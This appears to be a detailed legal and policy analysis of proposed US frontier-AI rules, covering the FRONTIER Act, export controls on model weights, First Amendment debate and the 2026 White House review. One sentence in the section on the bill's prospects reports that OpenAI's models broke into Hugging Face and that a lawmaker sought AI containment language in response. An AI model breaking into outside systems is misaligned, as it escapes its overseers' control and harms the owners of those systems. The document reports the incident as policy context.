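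### Publishing and sharing weights under the bill

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in a model's deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and it gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. A company that has sold access to a closed model for a year and then publishes the weights would therefore have to publish a new transparency report by the day of release. The Under Secretary would write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Releasing an old model might not count if the model adds nothing to the risks from newer ones, because a new assessment might not be necessary.

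A developer that publishes weights from the start must produce a report anyway, because the model is new. In either case, the developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights. The bill imposes no waiting period, and officials do not have to read the report before the public can download the model.

The report's contents also depend on the developer's tier, though less explicitly than in New York. Every frontier developer must give a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended use and any restrictions. The list also includes assessments of catastrophic risk "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but only large developers must have such a framework. So a developer in the lowest tier could apparently publish a complete report without a risk assessment.

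The definition of "deploy" gives researchers some help because it excludes making a model available to a third party for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating that model. A company could give its unreleased weights to a university laboratory that looks for dangerous capabilities without either having to publish a report. This works as a narrow research exemption based on activity, so it applies equally to a safety company or a government institute.

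The exclusion for evaluation does not cover most other research. Giving a chemist access to the model to predict reactions would count as deployment, because she would not be evaluating it. Putting weights on a public site "for research" would not qualify under the bill either, since a developer could hardly show that most people who downloaded them meant to evaluate the model. New York's original text had a slightly wider exclusion, which also covered sharing a model to evaluate other frontier models.

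Suppose a frontier model leaked the way Meta's research-only LLaMA did, although LLaMA itself was far below 10^26 operations. The original sharing might fall outside "deploy" if its main purpose was evaluation. The leak would still be unauthorised access to the weights, which the bill treats as a critical safety incident even if nobody comes to harm, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. New York requires a report of such a leak only if it results in death or injury.

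The same clause creates a problem for weights that a developer publishes on purpose, because a critical safety incident also includes unauthorised modification. A permissive licence authorises modification, so the developer would not have to report anything that users do to the weights. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the developer might have to report each altered version that comes to its attention. A developer could therefore avoid reporting by dropping the restriction, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

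### Emergency orders and published weights

The bill's strongest power, which applies to all three tiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

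The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

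If the order arrives before publication, the developer may not upload the weights, so the order works on an open-weight model just as it does on a closed one. After publication, its reach depends on whom it binds, namely the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. This resembles the federal rule on court injunctions, under which an injunction generally does not bind people who act independently.

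| Who has the weights | What an order could do |
|---|---|
| The developer | Make it stop running the model and take down its own download page |
| A site that hosts the developer's page | Probably make it remove the page, once it has notice of the order |
| A cloud company that runs the model under a contract with the developer | Probably make it stop |
| A cloud company that downloaded the model independently | Probably nothing |
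| A stranger who downloads, modifies or reposts a copy | Nothing, unless the stranger is working with the developer |

Under another clause, unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to any model that someone makes by modifying the original's weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This stops a developer from avoiding an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. But the clause doesn't add to the people covered, so an independent programmer with a modified copy still seems to be outside the order.

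Wide distribution of a model's weights could even help its developer get an order lifted. The Secretary must rescind an order if the developer's own activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer whose weights are already on thousands of machines could argue that restoring its own download page would add almost no danger. The Secretary could answer that an official, easily found copy would still bring the model to new users, but the developer's argument gets stronger as copies spread.

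The Secretary can learn of a dangerous open model from a very large developer before its release, because a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers must register and send in summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't have to do either, and its first communication with the government about a new model could be the report it publishes alongside the weights.

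### A university consortium above 10^26 operations

Suppose ten American universities set up a separate non-profit body to train an open language model for science, using 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Scaling up from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the training takes

(1.1 × 10^26 ÷ 3.8 × 10^25) × 30.8 million ≈ 89 million chip-hours.

At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs about $180 million. The consortium becomes a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act as soon as it starts the run.

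The consortium would become a large developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. It could carry out five such runs in that time and still be below the spending threshold. Computing time donated by a public centre would probably not count, since the bill counts amounts "paid or incurred". The universities' own revenue and spending would not count either, as long as none of them controls the consortium. Even if one university with a multi-billion-dollar budget ran the whole project itself, it would exceed the revenue threshold but not the spending threshold, so the bill would protect it where California's revenue test would not.

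The consortium's duties are light. It must publish a transparency report before or when it first deploys the model, and report serious incidents. It can send the weights to outside specialists for safety testing without first publishing the report. Giving the weights to a member university's chemists for their own experiments may count as deployment, because the members are legally separate from the consortium and could be third parties. The simplest course would be to publish the short report before anyone outside the project gets access.

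However, the federal penalty clause applies to every tier, unlike the main ones in California and New York, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A court would presumably impose much less on a university that published its report a week late, but a group of academics with no compliance staff would still face a legal risk that none of the state laws creates for it in practice.

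### An open-weight company that spends $4 billion

Suppose an independent company publishes all its models as open weights. Over the past 36 months, it has spent $4 billion on AI development, mostly investors' money, and earned $40 million by helping customers run the models. Its newest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

The company has spent four times the threshold for the large tier, but its revenue is $10 million too low. Because a developer must meet both tests, the company stays in the lowest tier with the university consortium and needs no safety framework, audit or registration. Even if it spent $40 billion, it would not move up unless its revenue also rose. If it published a model that helped people build weapons, it would have had no duty to assess that danger beforehand, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order if someone noticed the danger in time.

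The period over which the bill counts revenue makes this position less stable than it looks. If the company earned $40 million every year, its 36-month total would be $120 million and it would be a large developer. Suppose instead that it earned nothing in the first year and $20 million in each of the next two. If sales continue at that rate, each new month adds about $1.67 million and removes a month with no sales. After seven months the total is

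$40 million + 7 × $1.67 million ≈ $51.7 million,

and the company enters the large tier. It then has 90 days to publish a framework and arrange an audit, assuming the bill has been in force for at least a year.

An affiliate's revenue can have the same effect immediately. If a technology group with billions in sales controls the company, the group's revenue counts, so the company is a large developer however little its own models earn. The revenue of an investor without control does not count, even if that investor provided most of the $4 billion. The bill defines affiliates as entities linked "through an intermediary", while New York's law covers control "directly or indirectly". A parent that owns the company directly could therefore argue that it is not an affiliate under the bill. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a small amendment would fix it.

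The revenue test therefore works partly as an exemption for open weights, although the bill never describes it as one. A company that gives its main product away will usually earn less than one that sells access, so it can build a more expensive model before the heavier duties apply. This helps independent open-weight companies but not Meta or Alibaba, whose other businesses put them above all of these revenue thresholds. Lower revenue does not make a model less capable, and $4 billion is clearly enough to pay for a safety framework and an audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would bring the company into the large tier, but also a university with a large general budget. A test based only on spending would cover the company without covering the university.

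The table compares both examples under the main versions of these laws, assuming that the consortium has little revenue of its own and that each law applies where they work.

| Law or bill | University consortium | Open-weight company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All duties | All duties |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Probably exempt for academic research | All duties, including the ban on unsafe deployment |
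| SB 53 | Basic reports | Basic reports |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably exempt if all members are New York colleges, otherwise basic reports | Basic reports |
| June 2026 federal draft | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Basic reports; emergency orders | Basic reports; emergency orders |

The company's position changed most between versions of the RAISE Act. The first version measured a developer's spending on computing power, and the company would have passed the $100 million threshold long ago. During negotiations with the governor, California's revenue test replaced that measure, so New York's final law puts much lighter duties on a developer that spends heavily but has little revenue.

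### Prospects and effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, was pressing in late August for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

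If it passed, the Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets. CalCompute would be unaffected because it imposes no obligations on developers. New York's university clause would have no purpose once the duties it exempts colleges from were gone, and a New York college that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish the federal report like any other frontier developer.

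## Export licences and the exemption for published work

US export control is already a licensing regime in the strict sense. The Export Administration Regulations forbid sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad without a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Unlike most of the frontier AI bills, they exclude published work and fundamental research. As a result, a company may need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it worldwide.

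In these regulations, "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, so a laboratory that sends nothing abroad may still need a licence to share either with a foreign student. Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The two exclusions take an item out of the regulations altogether, although sanctions law may still apply.

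### Published work

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or placing it in an open library is enough. For most software, the developer does not have to notify anyone, and the exemption applies regardless of what the software can do. The exceptions are some encryption software and certain files for making firearms.

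The American condition concerns redistribution, so it differs from the EU's test for open-source models. A licence that lets anyone redistribute a model but forbids military use would probably satisfy the American rule, while in the EU the answer would depend on whether the ban was proportionate. Meta's first LLaMA, which only approved researchers could download, would probably not have counted as published at first. But the regulation does not specify who has to make the software available, so the leak soon afterwards might have been enough to exempt it.

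Before publication, authors may also send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. Model weights are not on the list, so a laboratory that relied on this clause to send a model abroad would have to argue that weights are a representation of knowledge.

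### Fundamental research

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (section 734.8) excludes the results of fundamental research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share results of that kind, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition does not mention universities, so a company laboratory that publishes its work can also qualify, while a university loses the exclusion for results it keeps secret.

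Some kinds of review before publication do not remove the exclusion. A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information, and a university may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to a government review keep the exclusion if they then release it in line with the review. A laboratory should therefore not lose the exclusion by joining the White House's voluntary review of frontier models.

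The table applies both sections to a model's weights.

| Situation | Outside the regulations? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights and pass them on | Yes | They are published |
| Approved researchers can download the weights but may not pass them on | Probably not | The licence restricts dissemination |
| A laboratory is training a model that it intends, and is free, to publish | Yes, if the research is fundamental | The results are intended for publication |
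| A university decides to keep its finished weights private | No | The decision to restrict them ends the exclusion |
| A company lends its closed weights to a university | No | The exclusion covers results of research, not controlled material used in it |
| The university publishes a paper about those weights | The paper only | The weights are still restricted |

The EU's research exemption normally ends when a laboratory releases its model, but the American one applies only if the laboratory intends to release it. Suppose the university laboratory from the first section plans to publish its 200-billion-parameter chemistry model, and one of its doctoral students is a foreign national. The student needs no export licence to work with the weights as long as the laboratory still plans to publish them. If tests then show that the model gives useful advice on nerve agents and the laboratory decides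 to withhold it, the export regulations apply to the weights from that moment. This precaution therefore creates a legal risk for the laboratory, although whether the student then needs a licence depends on how the government classifies the weights and on the student's nationality.

### Daniel Bernstein's encryption program

The government once refused to apply these exclusions to encryption software, and the resulting dispute still shapes the argument about AI. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later in English instructions that restated the code. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three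 required a licence. It did not concede that the paper was unrestricted until after he had sued.

President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department in 1996, but publication still required a licence. Posting encryption code online counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. The new rules made an exception for source code printed in a book, but not for the same code on a floppy disk.

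Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and in 1997 that the Commerce Department's rules were unconstitutional, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two to one.

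The panel gave three reasons for its decision. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges considered "little better than no constraint at all". The rules also applied to expression, because programmers write source code for other people to read and use it to explain their methods. A computer cannot run it until another program translates it into machine-readable object code. Finally, the procedure gave applicants too little protection. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

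The government had argued that it was controlling what the software did rather than what it expressed. The panel answered that code can both perform a function and express ideas, but it ruled only on source code and expressly declined to address object code. That limit matters for AI because weights, like object code, are long strings of numbers that people cannot usefully read.

The decision never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in September 1999, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein continued his case against the new rules. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of them, according to Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 for lack of standing.

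### From a licence to a notice

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) let developers publish encryption source code without a government review. They only had to email the code or its web address to the bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, by the time they posted it. People who later used the code did not have to send anything. Under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden recipient.

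The government later relaxed the requirement further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public encryption source code is now outside the regulations, and a developer has to send a notice only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". The section still states that the government controls encryption for its ability to encrypt, not for any ideas it conveys, a distinction the Ninth Circuit panel rejected.

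The rule for encryption therefore changed from a licence requirement to a duty to notify officials by email, which is tolerable if they mainly want to study new encryption methods. Notification would be much less useful for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the email could arrive just as the model became available for public download.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department first applied export controls to model weights in January 2025, in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the framework concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. Open weights needed no licence because they counted as published.

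The threshold also depended on what open developers had released. A closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model needed no licence, even if it had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. This made sense because a foreign buyer who cannot get a closed model loses little if a better one is free to download. But each new open model could reduce the number of closed models that needed a licence, and the government had no say in when that happened.

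At first the exemption for open weights made almost no difference, because even Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold. The department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at that time. If an open developer had later trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it could have posted the weights on Hugging Face without a licence, but it would have needed one to send them privately to a data centre in a restricted country.

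The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries placed in a second tier. It did not mention the rule's treatment of open weights.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

The department returned to AI models on 12 June 2026, ten days after the White House's order on voluntary reviews, when it applied export controls to two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from public use, in the United States as well as abroad. One likely reason is that a company serving the general public cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals.

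The controls ended in stages. In late June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that let its employees and more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed unavailable while the Pentagon and the National Security Agency considered it, and the government cleared it soon afterwards. No court appears to have ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

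Neither exclusion could help Anthropic, because its weights were not public and it did not intend to publish them. If it had already published them, they would have been outside the regulations. On paper, then, the June controls could stop Anthropic from selling supervised access to a model but could not have restricted public copies of the same model. It is hard to imagine a company testing this, because it would give away its most valuable product and antagonise a government that has other ways to put pressure on it.

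### The incentive to publish

Critics can fairly say that such a system rewards what it is meant to prevent, which is weights reaching hostile governments and criminals. A developer needs permission to send weights to one vetted customer in a restricted country, but not to release them to everyone, including those governments and criminals. Under the 2025 rule, publishing a model's weights would also have lifted the licence requirement for any less powerful closed models that other companies owned.

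Most companies have little incentive to publish a leading model's weights to avoid the licence requirement, because they would give up much of the income from the model, usually far more than licence applications would cost. The exclusion for published weights matters more to companies that earn their money in other ways, such as selling cloud services or advertising, and to those that have not yet decided whether to publish. It gives them one more reason to release their weights openly.

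Defenders of the exclusion reply that controlling published material is futile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) made this argument when it took some published object code out of the regulations. Anyone could already download the software, so ending the controls would have "no effect on export control policy". But the bureau also relied on the premise that no rule restricted people from making the software public in the first place. The government had chosen not to impose such a rule, and the dispute over AI models is mostly about whether it should restrict their initial release.

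Section 734.7 already excludes some gun files from the exemption for published work. Files posted online remain controlled if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly to make a firearm or its frame. Model weights are similar in that someone with the right hardware can run them without understanding them. The Commerce Department could add a comparable clause for the most capable models, which would require American developers to get a licence before posting the weights where foreigners could download them.

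Such a clause would work only before publication, and mainly against developers in the United States. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights from China, or remove copies of American models from computers abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of their models once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. The futility argument is therefore a strong objection to controlling models that are already public, but a weak one to reviewing new models.

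The other reply is that the Constitution forbids requiring a licence to publish. A control on weights works best before the developer posts them, but if weights are speech, that is also when the First Amendment protects the developer most strongly. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

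### Whether weights are speech

How much the government has to prove would depend on whether a court treats model weights as speech. If weights are not speech, a licence requirement for them raises no special First Amendment problem. If they are, the court would ask whether the rule depends on content. A rule that singles out particular topics or views faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest but need not be tailored to it as closely.

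Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are not speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly make a machine do something. Even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and understand what they express. In his view, the Bernstein panel established only that being code does not disqualify something as speech, which is a much narrower claim than the slogan "code is speech".

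Rozenshtein argues that model weights do not count as speech just because researchers learn a great deal from them. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, almost every object and act would qualify, because each conveys information about itself. Rozenshtein responds similarly to the comparison with scientific data, arguing that weights may be a compressed record of their training data, but people mostly use them to run a model.

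He allows for exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, although the government could still win. Restrictions on weights might also violate users' rights if they kept people from using a model at all. In 2024 he thought this was unlikely to matter, because most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. The June 2026 controls are a harder case for him because they took away access to the closed models themselves.

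Such users could rely on the argument in *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) that the First Amendment protects the outputs of AI models. Bartholdi reasons that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. This argument would help a user who has lost access to a chatbot more directly than a developer who wants to post weights, because a court could protect a model's outputs and still let the government require a licence to distribute the model.

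Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that the weights themselves should be protected. In his view, a language model's weights are data, not instructions, and represent a large body of human speech that the developer has selected and weighted. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms at huge scale. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of text for a language model differently. He limits the argument to language models and leaves aside models trained on other data, such as protein structures.

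He replies to Rozenshtein that people cannot read the pits on a CD-ROM either, and that courts protect music although it has no literal meaning. A model can also carry a point of view. One trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, and the Chinese Communist Party has released a chatbot trained to represent Xi Jinping's political thought.

The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays the same work each time, while a model can produce arguments for either side of almost any question. Paradis concedes that language models generally do not express a specific idea in the way a sentence does, but he finds nothing in existing law that requires them to. His examples of political bias are more persuasive. If the government licensed only models whose output praised the President, it would be hard to argue that the unreadability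 of the weights made the First Amendment irrelevant.

But those examples involve a government that cares about the opinions in a model's output. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of the output's political content, so a court could accept that weights are speech and still treat the rule as content-neutral. Paradis disagrees because he thinks limits on a model's size burden the speech inside it, much as limits on an image's resolution would burden the speech in the image. If courts rejected that comparison, compute thresholds would have a legal advantage over tests of what a model can do. A test for whether a model's answers explain how to make a pathogen is a better measure of danger, but it depends on the content of those answers.

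### Licences, secrecy and procedure

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis about which parts of a model the First Amendment protects. Paradis would give weights the strongest protection and most algorithms less. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights. The abstract of a later version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, says only that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection.

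Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway. A licence for releasing a model would then be an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. They also expect courts to give weight to the government's interest in safety. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous open model could help such organisations similarly. The comparison is imperfect because the group in *Holder* was working with particular organisations, whereas a developer who posts weights may have no contact with the people who misuse them.

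Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher call this a "classic" prior restraint, for which the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Supreme Court applied that test in 1971 when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government's main success came in 1979, when a federal district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was right.

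A researcher's paper therefore has a much stronger claim to protection than the model it describes, although the export regulations treat them alike once both are public. If Rozenshtein is right about weights, Congress could require a licence to publish the most capable models without changing the exclusions for papers and source code.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards for release licences, taken from earlier Supreme Court cases. The table applies them to the old encryption rules and to the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, the strictest American permit proposal.

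| Safeguard | Encryption licences in the 1990s | Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | None beyond national security and foreign policy interests | A list of considerations, with most standards left to the agency |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, then no deadline if the case went to the President | 60 days |
| Review by a court | None | Yes, after an appeal inside the agency |
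| Government must justify a refusal | No, a possible conflict with its interests was enough | Doubtful, because developers had to supply evidence of safety |

The last safeguard is difficult for any safety licence to meet. Mark and Scher want developers to show that a model is safe before release, but they also list a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A licence can do both if the developer has to produce test results and the government then has to explain why they are inadequate. A rule that bans release whenever safety is unproven would be much more vulnerable in court.

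Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This seems sensible, since a law with fair procedures could survive whether or not weights count as speech. Current practice falls short of this. In June the government decided by letter who could use Mythos 5, and it has not published its August framework for the voluntary review, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

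Short deadlines would be riskier for open weights than for closed models. The law can let a developer release a closed model while officials finish testing it, then withdraw it if the tests go badly. Published weights can't be recalled, so a law that automatically approved an open model after 60 days would make the approval permanent in practice, even if officials found a serious danger the next day. Lawmakers could instead let the government ask a judge for more time, with evidence of the specific danger it is investigating. The developer would get a prompt hearing, and the weights would stay private until the judge ruled.

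## The White House review of frontier models and its exclusion of open weights

At the end of July 2026, federal agencies finished the framework for the voluntary review in President Trump's 2 June order and left open models out. They have not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about the exclusion comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The June order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order sets no threshold in computing power or revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling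 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered model.

The other task was the voluntary framework, which lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners do. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last, though some news reports describe the 30 days as the period before public release. A May draft would have allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

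The order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models, but it limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control law. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who thought the review had become a licensing requirement could not sue on the basis of the no-licensing statement alone.

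### The August framework

On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with company staff at the White House. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. Ramkumar (2026) reported the exclusion of open-weight models in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, as did Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government has confirmed little beyond the framework's existence. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an official index that lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

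| Feature of the review | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Published order |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The NSA's director, using classified benchmarks | Published order |
| Covered model | Closed, state of the art and a national security risk | Unnamed people (Axios) |
| Open models | Excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Unnamed people (Axios; Ramkumar and Dahlkamp and colleagues for the exclusion only) |
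| Nationality of the exempt open developers | American | Unnamed people (Ramkumar) |
| State of the model when submitted | As close to public release as possible | Unnamed people (Axios) |
| Security during the review | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Unnamed people (Axios) |
| Reviewers | Various officials, with no single office in charge | Unnamed people (Axios) |

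The exclusion is fairly well supported, since three news organisations reported it independently and POLITICO alone had three sources. The definition of a covered model is less certain. Ramkumar's sources described state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, while Axios's sources mentioned national security risks more generally and said the framework did not clearly define either condition. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking might therefore be covered under one account but not the other. The benchmarks the order requires would not reveal this danger, because they measure only cyber capabilities.

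People familiar with the framework expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They thought it might not cover Meta and SpaceX, even for closed models, because their systems were less advanced. The "state of the art" condition would also have excluded most open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models did not yet match the best American systems. The explicit exclusion of open weights changes the result only for an open model that catches up with those systems. It also spares developers of open models just behind the frontier from guessing what "state of the art" means.

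### How two developers would proceed

Suppose two American companies each finish a model with leading hacking abilities on 1 September. One plans to sell access to its model and the other to publish the weights.

The first company asks the government whether its model is covered. The NSA's director decides. The company may not see the full results, because the order tells agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate". If the model is covered and the company takes part, it gives officials a nearly finished version under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, interprets the limits on employees' access to mean that the company's staff could use the model less, or not at all, during the review. A company that had been using the model to write code would have to interrupt that work.

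If officials take the full 30 days, the trusted partners get the model on 1 October and the public gets it some time later. The order gives officials no power to forbid the launch if the tests go badly. The company could also skip the review, but industry executives told Ramkumar that this would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged after the launch.

The second company can publish its weights on 1 September without asking for a designation or choosing partners. Nothing in the framework would restrict the model afterwards, but other laws still apply. For example, California would require a transparency report if the company had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

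Whether a model is "open" is harder to determine before its release. During a pre-release review, nobody outside either company has the weights, so the exclusion must depend on what the developer intends to do. Some plans fall between the two examples. A company might sell access for three months and then publish the weights, or publish a small version and keep the best one closed. In the first case, the model is closed when it reaches the market, which would be a good reason to review it. The published accounts do not explain how the framework treats such plans, or whether a model counts as open if its licence limits commercial use, as Llama's does.

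A company with both closed and open-weight models could face a review for only the closed ones. Meta, which has both, released an open-weight model within days of the briefing, according to the commentary site SmarterX. Meta must have trained the model and planned its launch earlier, so the timing does not show that the exclusion prompted the release.

### Universities

Neither the order nor the published accounts of the framework mention universities. The order allows agencies to share their model assessments with "researchers", but that provision does not give researchers an exemption.

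Most universities would not need a research exemption. The 200-billion-parameter chemistry model from the first section would almost certainly fall outside the review because it would be far less capable at hacking than the leading models. If the laboratory planned to publish the weights, the exclusion of open models would probably apply as well. A university that trained a leading closed model would apparently be in the same position as a company.

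The review affects academics more as users of closed models. When a company first releases a model only to trusted partners, other researchers have to wait. The order does not prevent a university security laboratory from asking to become a partner, but officials have not published the list of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI went through a government review before the framework existed. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but officials were worried about the model's cybersecurity abilities. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reports that the White House compared them to those of Anthropic's Mythos. At the government's request, OpenAI first previewed the model for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive,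 Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government towards general release as fast as possible.

The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The public got the model the next day. The delay lasted 13 days. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes the model as the first American frontier model that the government cleared through such a process. Officials did not finish the framework until about three weeks after the launch, so OpenAI had no completed rules explaining what it needed to show.

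The request also went further than the order. Section 3 provides for early access by the government and trusted partners but does not mention government approval for the general launch that follows.

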